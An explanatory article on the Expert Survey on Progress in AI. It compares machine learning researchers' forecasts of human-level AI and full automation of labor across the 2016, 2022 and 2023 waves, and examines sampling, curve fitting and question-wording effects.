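# How expert forecasts of human-level AI changed between the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys

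## The surveys and the questions they ask

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which machine learning researchers estimate when artificial intelligence will be able to do particular things, from folding laundry to every task that human workers do. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with university collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The main figure from each survey is the year by which the researchers, taken together, see an even chance that machines will outdo people at every task. That year was 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third, which came only fourteen months after the second. Interpreting this change requires knowing who answered and exactly what they were asked.

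Polls of this kind predate the series. The earliest known one dates from 1972, and Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, printed its results. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists had guessed how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence "at adult human level". Their answers were split roughly equally between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other poll on human-level AI from the next three decades. Several small ones followed in the 2000s, mostly at conferences, and ESPAI grew out of a poll held in 2012 and 2013. For that poll, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to about 550 people in four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two meetings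 on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They got 170 replies. The median reply gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040, and the medians of the four groups ran from 2040 to 2050. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The attendees of the meetings on general intelligence were the largest group and gave the earliest date.

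### Three waves

The first wave, or round, of ESPAI replaced these hand-picked groups with a list that anyone could reconstruct. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, invited all the researchers who had published the year before at two leading machine learning conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS). Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran that wave with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, who worked at Oxford and Yale. Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the second. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes it as a rerun of the first with almost all the questions identical. It went to a random half of the conference authors because another team was surveying the rest. For the third wave, Grace,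 Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, widened the list to six venues by adding three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR).

| Wave | Whom the team invited | When it was open | Responses | Answers on "every task" | Answers on "every occupation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 352 | 259 | 97 |
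| 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | 461 | 202 |
| 2023 | Authors in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI or JMLR | 11 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 1,714 | 774 |

The last two columns are much smaller than the fourth because nobody saw the whole questionnaire. Software dealt each person a random subset of the questions to keep the survey short, so a headline date from 2016 rests on 259 people at most, and the companion date for occupations on fewer than a hundred. (The 2016 counts also include some answers that later data cleaning would have thrown out.)

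The surveys put nearly the same questions to a new sample each time, a design called a repeated cross-section. A panel returns to the same people, as the project behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has done since 2025. In a repeated cross-section, answers can change because people changed their minds or because different people responded. Changes in wording could also affect the answers, so the teams left the old questions almost untouched. Zhang led a separate follow-up in 2019 that changed many questions, including the definition of human-level AI, and AI Impacts considers much of the follow-up's data not directly comparable with the series.

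### Every task, or every occupation

Müller and Bostrom had coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The ESPAI team kept the name, HLMI for short, but made the definition harder to meet. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that was bad at surgery could meet the older definition, but under the new one the date is delayed if there is even one task that machines can't do better, more cheaply and without human help. The new wording is looser in one respect, because "machines" is plural and a collection of specialised systems could presumably meet it together. On balance, Grace and colleagues thought their definition was more demanding, and expected older surveys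 to give earlier dates for that reason alone.

The definition came with three instructions. Respondents were to ignore any part of a task where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They were to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their forecasts should leave out the chance of a war that halts research. They were also to "think feasibility, not adoption". If machines could do all the work in 2050 but firms, unions or regulators kept people in their jobs until 2090, the right answer would be 2050.

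A smaller group of respondents was asked about individual occupations first. They read that an occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, again with the reminder about feasibility. They then gave forecasts for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, and for an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable. Finally, they were asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point "when all occupations are fully automatable".

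In all three surveys, the forecast date for FAOL was more than sixty years after the date for HLMI. In principle, FAOL should come very soon after HLMI at the latest, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every job. Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the gap must come from the questions. Besides defining their events differently, the questions differ in two ways. The FAOL question followed questions about particular jobs, and only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without disruption.

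The team also used a third, indirect method to estimate a date, borrowed from the economist Robin Hanson. It asked some respondents how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the subfield had covered in that time. If a subfield had covered a fifth of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another forty at the same pace. The team never used these answers in its headline numbers.

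### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent in these surveys gives three forecasts, each pairing a number of years with a probability. The software randomly assigns respondents to one of two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the probabilities are 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent fills in the years. In the fixed-years framing, the years are given and the respondent fills in the probabilities.

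In the May 2016 survey, the software split researchers into two groups. One group answered the fixed-probabilities version in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, stating how many years they expected to pass until there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. The other group were asked "How likely is it that HLMI exists" 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. A researcher who would answer 10, 30 and 70 years to the first version should, with the same beliefs, answer about 11%, 30% and 65% to the second.

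Those figures come from drawing a smooth curve through her first set of answers. The analysts use a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, and two numbers fix its shape and its stretch along the time axis. For this researcher a good choice is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/18) · e^(−t/18)

where t is the number of years from the survey and F(t) is the probability that HLMI exists by then. At 10, 30 and 70 years the formula gives 10.7%, 49.6% and 90.0%, which is within one percentage point of what she typed. With three answers and only two numbers to adjust, the curve can seldom hit every point exactly, so the analysts take the one that comes closest. Once they have it they can read off a probability for any year, including years that she never considered.

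Both framings sample the same curve, so logically they should agree. In practice, the fixed-years framing gives later dates and relies more on the fitted curve. In 2016, the median answers in that framing were 1% in ten years, 10% in twenty and 30% in forty. A typical respondent therefore gave no probability as high as 50%, and the 50% date had to be extrapolated from the curve's formula.

The questions about tasks and occupations used time horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years. The HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50 because of a typing error in 2016, and the later surveys kept 40 for consistency. The 2016 paper lists the years as 10, 25 and 50, which does not match the questionnaire that respondents saw.

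The analysts average the individual curves, giving both framings equal weight, to produce the aggregate forecast. Its median date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. A median date of 2060 means that the respondents' probabilities for HLMI by 2060 average 50%. This doesn't imply that half of them expect HLMI before 2060 and half after. Since people answer in years from the present, a median date also depends on when the survey took place. The horizon is the number of years from the survey to the median date. For the imaginary researcher it is 30 years, which puts her median date at 2046.

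Published charts usually show a bar around the median date. The bar is the 25–75% interval, the years over which the forecast rises from a 25% to a 75% chance. For the imaginary researcher, it runs from about 17 to about 48 years after the survey, or from 2033 to 2064. For the aggregate forecast, its width reflects both each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement among respondents. A larger sample would not shrink it much, because surveying more people does not make each of them more certain. The bar is easy to mistake for a margin of error, but the papers plot sampling error separately, as a band around the aggregate curve. That band was thinner in 2023. Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample and not a convergence in respondents' predictions.

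### The tasks

In 2016 almost everyone expected HLMI and FAOL to be decades away, so they are useless for checking whether the respondents can forecast. The narrower questions, which every wave also asked, are more helpful for this. They covered 32 specific tasks, in the same two framings, and each respondent gave dates for four chosen at random. These tasks and the four occupations are the survey's milestones.

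A task counts as "feasible" when at least one of the labs with the most resources "could implement it in less than a year". Respondents were to disregard whether any lab would want to, so a task can become feasible before any machine has done it, and even if no machine ever does. This is a lower threshold than HLMI, which requires machines that can already do the work. It is also harder to check afterwards, because someone has to judge what a lab could have done with a year's effort.

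The list dates from 2016, when much of the visible progress in AI was in game-playing, and a good part of it concerns games. One task is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. According to the questionnaire, DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and the champion Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life. Other tasks include translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document, as scholars did with the Rosetta Stone; folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee; writing a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list; and matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. Some of these tasks have a clear pass mark, but people could disagree about whether an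 AI had done others, such as writing a best-seller.

The 2023 survey added seven tasks, bringing the total to 39. The new tasks are to build a website that handles payments from scratch, find and patch a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, download and fine-tune an open-source language model, replicate a published machine learning study, carry out a new study and write it up to conference standard, install the electrical wiring in a new house, and solve one problem from a list of long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems. In all seven, the system gets a short brief and then no further input from humans, a condition that is rare among the older tasks.

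The team kept all 32 original tasks when it added new ones in 2023, whether or not its members thought machines could already do them. It changed the wording only where a description had gone out of date. Some respondents may therefore have given future dates for milestones that had already been reached.

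## What changed between 2016, 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues published four dates for each survey. The headline date is the one for a 50% chance of HLMI, and the other three moved differently. The table lists each date, with the number of years from the survey year in brackets.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 (45 years) | 2060 (38 years) | 2047 (24 years) |
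| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 (9 years) | 2029 (7 years) | 2027 (4 years) |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 (122 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 2116 (93 years) |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 (20 years) | 2050 (28 years) | 2037 (14 years) |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

Only the first row, the 50% date for HLMI, fits the usual summary that researchers' forecasts held steady for six years and then changed. The 10% date for HLMI moved four years later in 2022 and two years earlier in 2023, leaving it two years later than in 2016. The FAOL dates moved much later in 2022 and then earlier again in 2023. Compared with 2016, the 50% date for FAOL was 22 years earlier in 2023, and the 10% date was one year later.

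### Why other years appear elsewhere

Sources often give slightly different years for the same forecast. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues reported 45 years until a 50% chance of HLMI and 122 years until a 50% chance of FAOL. Counting the 45 years from the survey, which ran in May and June 2016, gives 2061, while counting from the paper's publication in 2017 gives 2062. They also rounded 122 years to 120 in the abstract, which is probably why the journal version of the 2023 paper gives 2136 for FAOL in its main text and 2138 in its appendix.

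The 2022 survey has two dates for a different reason. The day after it closed, Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported a date of 2059, 37 years away. Before the 2023 survey, the team improved its data cleaning and changed some of its code, and the same answers then gave 2060, as Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote. That one-year change is as large as the difference between the 2016 survey's date of 2061 and the revised 2022 date of 2060, so it's safest to treat that difference as zero.

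A 2019 follow-up survey also gives no sign of a dip or peak in forecasts between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people contacted for the first time in the follow-up gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060. The table omits this figure because the follow-up changed the definition.

### Dates and horizons

In her first report on the 2022 survey, Grace wrote that the timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016, because the horizon had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so even an unchanged forecast of 2061 would have been only 39 years away by 2022. The forecast date itself moved two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059. In the recleaned data, it moved only one year.

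The right measure of whether researchers changed their minds depends on what a respondent with no new information would have said six years later. In 2016, respondents gave some probability to HLMI arriving before the middle of 2022, and it did not arrive. Someone who kept to the 2016 forecast would have to spread that probability over the remaining years, and so would give slightly later dates in 2022.

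The size of the push is easy to estimate. Let F(t) be the probability, as of 2016, that HLMI arrives within t years. For someone who knows that it did not arrive in the first six, the probability of arrival by year t becomes

G(t) = (F(t) − F(6)) / (1 − F(6))

A gamma curve through the two published points of the 2016 forecast, 10% at nine years and 50% at 45, gives F(6) ≈ 6%. G then reaches 50% where F reaches about 53%, which is around 2065. It reaches 10% where F reaches about 16%, around 2029. (The averaged forecast is not exactly a gamma curve, so these years are rough.)

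Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. The 2016 forecast, updated for six years without HLMI, also gives a 10% date of 2029, so the move from 2025 to 2029 does not mean that researchers had become more doubtful about early arrival. Their 50% date is about five years earlier than the same update implies. By this measure, researchers had already shifted somewhat towards earlier arrival by 2022, even though the headline 50% date had stayed about the same.

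The same calculation for October 2023 gives a 50% date of about 2066 and a 10% date of about 2031, whereas the survey's actual answers were 2047 and 2027. Here the change is large on any measure. The 50% date is some nineteen years earlier than the old forecast implies, and the 10% date only about four. Between 2016 and 2023, though, both horizons fell by roughly half, from 45 years to 24 for the 50% date and from nine to four for the 10% date. The whole HLMI curve contracted towards the present, and the 10% date moved by fewer years because it was only nine years away to begin with.

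FAOL does not follow this pattern. Its 50% horizon grew from 122 years in 2016 to 142 in 2022, although the passage of time alone would have shortened it. Much of the increase could be chance, because both figures come from small samples and forecasts of events more than a century away vary greatly from person to person. Grace and colleagues published tests of the change from 2022 to 2023 but not of the change from 2016 to 2022.

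### How large a shift chance could produce

Each survey wave is a sample, so its average would be somewhat different with another group of researchers. To check whether the 2023 shift was larger than that variation, Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap version of Yuen's test. Yuen's test compares the averages of two groups after discarding a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers in each. The trimming matters because some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number, and in 2023 the team coded these answers as 100,000,000 years. An ordinary average would mostly reflect how many people gave such answers. In the bootstrap version, a computer redraws samples from the data many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone tends to produce.

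They ran it only on the fixed-probabilities framing, which about half of those who answered the HLMI question in 2023 had received (875 of 1,712). A selection of the results:

| Question | How much sooner in 2023 than in 2022 | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 years | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| FAOL | 37.5 years | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| The occupation a respondent named as among the last | 31.7 years | 4.5 to 59.0 |
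| AI researcher | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 years | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Best-selling novel or story | 6.1 years | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Publishable mathematical theorems | −0.1 years | −7.4 to 7.2 |

If researchers' views had not changed, a gap as large as the one for HLMI would turn up about once in ten thousand tries (p = .0001), and one as large as that for FAOL about once in two hundred (p = .0052). Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain either change, but the size of the FAOL change is very uncertain, with an interval from 13 to 62 years.

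Grace and colleagues report the 12.5-year drop as a change in the predicted time until a 50% chance of human-level AI. A little over one year of that drop reflects the time that passed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the predicted date itself moved about eleven years earlier.

The test left out respondents in the fixed-years framing, who were given years and typed probabilities. Their forecast horizon fell by twelve years, from 46 in Grace's first report on the 2022 survey to 34 in 2023. The horizon for respondents who typed years also fell by twelve, from 29 to 17, so the shift does not depend on how the survey asked the question.

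The test can't rule out that a different mixture of people answered in 2023, which is a separate problem.

### Tasks and occupations

Forecasts for narrow tasks changed much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for the other 11. On average it moved one year earlier, with a standard deviation of two years. Grace and colleagues report a standard error for that average, a measure of how far chance might have moved it, of 0.18 years. A standard deviation of two years across 32 tasks would ordinarily imply about 0.35. The average change is clearly different from zero even with the larger figure, but it is very small beside the thirteen-year change in the forecast for human-level AI.

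Forecasts for seven of the 32 tasks moved significantly earlier at the 5% level in Yuen's test, where chance alone would produce one or two significant results. Five of the seven tasks involve language: writing a best-seller, giving good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer, transcribing speech in a noisy room, translating speech in a new language after learning it from subtitled films, and answering open-ended questions by searching the web. The other two are making a video of a scene from a new angle and having a two-legged robot beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres. The forecast for best-selling fiction moved the most. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait fell by more than half, which put the date at about 2030.

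Forecasts for StarCraft II, Angry Birds, outplaying professional testers at every Atari game, and assembling LEGO from instructions each changed by less than half a year. Each task got only about 250 estimates in 2023, and the test used about half of them, so it could easily have missed a real change of a year or two in any single task.

The size of the change varied more among the occupations. The combined forecast put all four earlier in 2023 than in 2022, but in Yuen's test the horizon for truck drivers did not change. The horizon shortened by three or four years for retail salespeople and by about six for surgeons. For AI researchers, the respondents' own occupation, it shortened by almost 22 years on the trimmed average, and AI Impacts puts the change in the combined forecast at about 25 years.

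Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at everything moved earlier, while most dates for particular near-term achievements moved later. Grace and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 tasks across the two surveys and found that 3 dates had moved earlier and 15 later. Among the four occupations, the dates for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson moved later, and only the date for AI researcher moved earlier.

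### What could produce that pattern

Much of the difference between the large shifts in distant dates and the small shifts in near ones is arithmetic. If researchers raised their probabilities slightly on every question, their distant dates would move much further than their near ones. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within forty years, and thinks it is equally likely to arrive in any given year if it has not arrived already. Her 50% date is then 78 years away. If she raises the 30% to 35%, her 50% date is 64 years away, more than thirteen years earlier. If she also raises the chance that AI can do some task within ten years from 50% to 55%, her 50% date for that task moves only about sixteen months earlier.

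Between 2022 and 2023 the 50% horizon fell by similar proportions for HLMI (37%) and FAOL (35%), although the two dates are far apart. At that rate, a task ten years away would have come about three and a half years closer. On average the tasks came a little over two years closer (the one year of earlier dates plus the fourteen months that had passed), and most of them were less than ten years away to begin with. The tasks' shorter horizons therefore explain most of why their dates moved less than those for the general questions, though perhaps not all of it.

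Near-term dates also have a floor. A forecast that stands at three years can't come forward by thirteen.

Forecast dates also move later as time passes without success, and short forecasts move more. A forecaster who gives a task the same chance of success each year, with even odds of success within six years, will still say six years after six years of failure, so her date will have moved six years later. The same wait moves the 2016 HLMI forecast only about four years later. This is a plausible reason why so many tasks had later dates in 2023 than in 2016, so those later dates needn't reflect any disappointment with the field.

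The general forecasts don't fit very well with the specific ones. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of producing theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, a forecast that had not changed since 2022 in the trimmed comparison. They gave 27 years, or 2050, for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics without human input. Yet they put HLMI at 2047, although it includes by definition doing mathematics better than mathematicians. Respondents do not seem to have based their HLMI forecast on the hardest tasks it includes. They may instead have answered from a general sense of how fast the field was moving, which could change sharply in a year while their views about theorem-proving stayed the same. This is a guess, since nobody asked them how they reached their numbers. The interval on the theorem comparison also extends seven years in either direction,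 so a moderate change in that forecast could have gone unnoticed.

Part of the 48-year fall in the FAOL date in 2023 may also be a return to normal. The 2022 date of 2164 was 26 years later than the 2016 date, possibly because the 2022 survey happened to draw an unusually sceptical couple of hundred people. This explanation doesn't work for HLMI, because its 2016 and 2022 dates agree.

### The fourteen months between the last two waves

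The second survey closed on 3 August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, and Grace and colleagues list other models released before the next survey, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chat, and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They also mention two widely signed open letters. One, from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The other, from the Center for AI Safety, was a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments had also begun to discuss regulation. However, two of the examples the team cites, President Biden's executive order of 30 October and the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November, came after the survey closed on 24 October 2023, so only the run-up to them can have influenced the answers.

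The surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of GPT-4 and the open letters, though the language tasks at the top of the list of movers point to ChatGPT. The team ran no survey between August 2022 and October 2023, and by the second date every respondent had lived through all of these events, so there is no group that had experienced only some of them. Even a monthly survey would have struggled to separate GPT-4 from the pause letter, which appeared eight days later. The questionnaire did not ask people whether or why their forecasts had changed, and few of the 2023 respondents can have answered the 2022 survey.

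Respondents did not seem more worried about AI's dangers in 2023 than in 2022, which is slight, indirect evidence that the open letters did not change minds mainly by alarming people. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, before either letter, and then only to 70% in 2023. In every survey, the median respondent also gave a 20% chance of an explosive speed-up in technology within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty years.

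This is only weak evidence against the letters as an explanation, because a person can decide that HLMI is coming sooner without deciding that it is more dangerous. Respondents' accounts of their own work also do not point to a sudden acceleration. The team asked them whether progress in their area was faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. The share who chose the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The four-point rise from 2022 to 2023 does not fit well with the idea that most researchers had just seen their own specialty speed up. They may have been reacting to what a few companies had built, or to other people's reactions.

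### The 2024 wave

Grace ran the survey a fourth time in 2024, only about a year after the third. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, posted in October 2025, she describes the results as "coming soon". They should help to show whether the shift to 2047 was a one-time change or the start of a steady move to earlier dates.

The results have been slow to appear. In May 2026 the October post was still the newest on the AI Impacts blog. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still cites the 2047 date from the 2023 survey, a forecast researchers made less than a year after GPT-4's release.

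## Experiments on question wording

The ESPAI team built wording experiments into every survey. Software assigned the question versions at random, and most groups had a hundred or more people, so the groups should be much alike in seniority, nationality and optimism. A large difference between their answers must therefore come from the wording. Grace and colleagues kept each person on one format throughout the 2023 survey to avoid confusion. Because nobody answered in both formats, the experiments measure how far wording moves a group's forecast, but not how many individuals would have contradicted themselves.

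### Typing years or typing probabilities

In 2023, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability of HLMI (the fixed-probabilities framing) put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability within a given number of years (the fixed-years framing) put it 34 years away. By Grace's first count, the two framings also differed by 17 years in 2022.

The team published the two 2016 curves only as a chart, but AI Impacts lists the median raw answers. Because of a typing error, the fixed-years version asked about 40 years, which was also the other group's median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI. If wording made no difference, the fixed-years group should have given HLMI about a 50% chance within 40 years, but its median answer was 30%. A gamma curve through that group's three medians (1%, 10% and 30%) reaches 50% after roughly 60 years.

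| Survey | Years to a 50% chance of HLMI, typing years | Years to a 50% chance of HLMI, typing probabilities | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (rough, from medians) | 40 | about 60 | 0.67 |
| 2022 | 29 | 46 | 0.63 |
| 2023 | 17 | 34 | 0.50 |

In the paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each person's horizon on the question wording and on personal details such as citations and region. The fixed-probabilities wording shortened the horizon by about 29% (p = 0.044). In the 2019 follow-up, *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues reported a 57% reduction from their own regression, but this seems to be a mistake. Their coefficient is −0.570 on the logarithm of years, which multiplies the horizon by about 0.57 and so shortens it by 43%. They also warn that none of their significant predictors would survive a correction for the number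 they tried. That matters less here than it usually would, because the same effect has appeared in four surveys.

The effect extends to narrow tasks, though less uniformly. For 13 of the 32 tasks in 2016, the group asked for years gave a median of less than ten years for a 50% chance. The group asked for probabilities was less confident about all 13 at the ten-year mark than those answers imply. For another 15 tasks, the first group's median was exactly ten years, which implies a 50% chance at ten years. The second group's median was lower for seven of them, exactly 50% for five and higher for three. So the gap in years varies between questions.

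AI Impacts had seen the same tendency when it tested most of the questions on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The tendency therefore does not come from expertise in AI.

### Why the two formats disagree

None of the ESPAI papers reports an experiment designed to explain the gap, and Zhang and colleagues left the question to future research. Several possible explanations can at least be compared with the published answers.

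Anchoring is the tendency for estimates to drift towards the numbers in a question. The earliest year that the fixed-years group saw was ten years away, which could well have made a task that seemed three or four years off look more distant. This fits the results for the 13 easy tasks but fits those for HLMI badly. The latest year shown was 40 years away, so anchoring should have pulled later forecasts towards it, but the fixed-years forecast for HLMI in 2016 was around 60 years away.

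A clean test would randomly assign respondents to different sets of years. The closest test so far is the 2019 follow-up, which replaced 10, 20 and 50 years with 1, 5 and 10 for its milestones. But it also changed the event from "feasible" to "achieved and made public", so the effect of the new years can't be isolated. Fixed answer options have also caused problems in other surveys. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticizes a question that let respondents choose from only three scenarios.

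Respondents may also be reluctant to type extreme probabilities, and there is some evidence of this at the high end. For six tasks, including folding laundry and answering factual questions by searching the web, the median respondent who was asked for years gave exactly ten years as the time to reach a 90% chance. The median respondent who was asked for probabilities gave the same tasks a 40% to 70% chance within ten years. This difference could equally mean that the respondents who gave years were overconfident. There is no sign of reluctance at the low end, where the median chance given for machines being able to replace AI researchers within ten years was 0%.

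People with no firm view may simply type 50%. Nine of the 32 tasks had a median of exactly 50% at ten years. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a later survey of AI researchers, found a hint of the same habit. It asked when AI systems with subjective experience will exist, and then asked researchers to guess the median answer of their own field. Researchers who answered in years guessed 2050 for a 50% chance, which matched the actual median. Those who answered in probabilities guessed 50% by 2034, when the actual median was 25%. The paper leaves open whether the format or the unusual subject was responsible. A default of 50% would make easy tasks look later and hard ones look earlier, so it can't explain the 1%, 10% and 30% that people gave HLMI in 2016.

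Some of the gap may come from respondents misreading the question, which asks for the chance that HLMI will have arrived by each date. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first ten years, a 30% chance in the next ten and a 40% chance in the twenty after that. She should answer 20%, 50% and 90%. If she gives the chance for each period instead, she answers 20%, 30% and 40%, and the curve fitted to her answers comes out far too late. In 2023, the team excluded the answers of 196 of the 2,778 respondents because their probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for a chance of arrival by a date. It could not detect the same mistake when the numbers happened to rise.

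The fixed-probabilities question also assumes that there is a year by which HLMI has a 90% probability, and a sceptic has to type "never" to object. In the fixed-years format, a sceptic can type a low probability. No wave tested whether this assumption affects forecasts, but unlike anchoring, it would explain the direction of the difference between the two formats for HLMI.

Curve-fitting adds uncertainty, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) discusses the judgement calls involved. But it can't fully explain the difference between the two question formats, because the raw answers for 40 years ahead also differ. The survey team doesn't know which format gives more accurate forecasts, so it averages the two.

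### Tasks against occupations

The wording of the event affects forecasts far more than the format of the answer. The 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

By their definitions, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive at almost the same time, because machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. If the dates differ at all, FAOL should come first, since some tasks may not be part of anyone's occupation. The FAOL wording is also slightly more lenient, because it only requires that machines "could be built" to do the work. AI Impacts concluded from the 2016 results that respondents had put the two events in the wrong order.

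"Every task" would seem to include noticing what needs doing and coordinating the work, since workers do both. This weakens the objection that an occupation is more than a set of tasks because someone has to do these things, though Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable.

The raw answers from 2016 differed widely between HLMI and FAOL. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL. Those who were asked for the probability within twenty years gave a median of 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

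Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause, and they suggest four differences that might explain it.

Only the HLMI question ruled out major disruption to science, so people who expect a war or a collapse might give later dates for FAOL. A gamma curve through the two published points of the 2023 FAOL forecast gives roughly a 16% chance by 2047, the year when HLMI reaches 50%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would need to see at least a two-in-three chance that some calamity halts research before 2047. To explain the thousandfold difference in 2016, they would need to be nearly certain of one within twenty years. The difference in wording may account for a few years of the gap, but it is unlikely to account for all seventy.

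Other answers are evidence against the idea that respondents thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. In 2016, the median respondent among those asked for a number of years gave 10 for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers, so the desk job came last. In 2023, the survey team sorted the occupations that respondents had named as likely to be among the last automated. Computer and mathematical work was the largest category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare, which includes some physical jobs, with 56. Researchers seem mostly to have thought that jobs like their own would be automated last.

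Respondents may also have read FAOL as the actual replacement of workers, despite the reminder about feasibility. The team raised this possibility because of its experience testing the questions, and "full automation of labor" does sound like a description of an economy in which nobody works. However, the same respondents gave only ten years for truck drivers in 2016, which leaves little room for decades of slow adoption. The gap also appeared before respondents saw the phrase, since the median for the single occupation "AI researcher" was 50 years, already later than the other group's 40 years for every task.

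The order of the questions, with individual jobs before FAOL, is the explanation that best fits the evidence. In 2016, respondents who were asked for years gave medians of 50, 100 and 200 years for the job they expected to be among the last automated, at the three probabilities, and 50, 90 and 200 years for FAOL. They appear to have reused their date for the hardest job they could think of when answering the FAOL question. That is sensible, because all occupations can be automated only once the last one can. The HLMI group was not prompted to think of the hardest task.

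The FAOL date is not necessarily the better forecast. Thinking of a hard case may correct a careless answer, or it may lead respondents to give one obstacle too much weight. To separate the explanations, the team could ask one random group about FAOL without the preceding questions about jobs, and another about HLMI after those questions, but it has not reported doing either. The headline date uses only the HLMI answers, and AI Impacts warned in 2022 that this probably made it earlier than an estimate based on the whole survey.

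### Example odds and the risk of extinction

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, reports a much larger wording effect. The researchers ran a forecasting tournament and surveyed 912 college graduates alongside it. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events with their odds, and asked for odds instead of a percentage. The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, almost six orders of magnitude lower. Since the examples and the format changed together, it isn't clear which contributed more to the drop.

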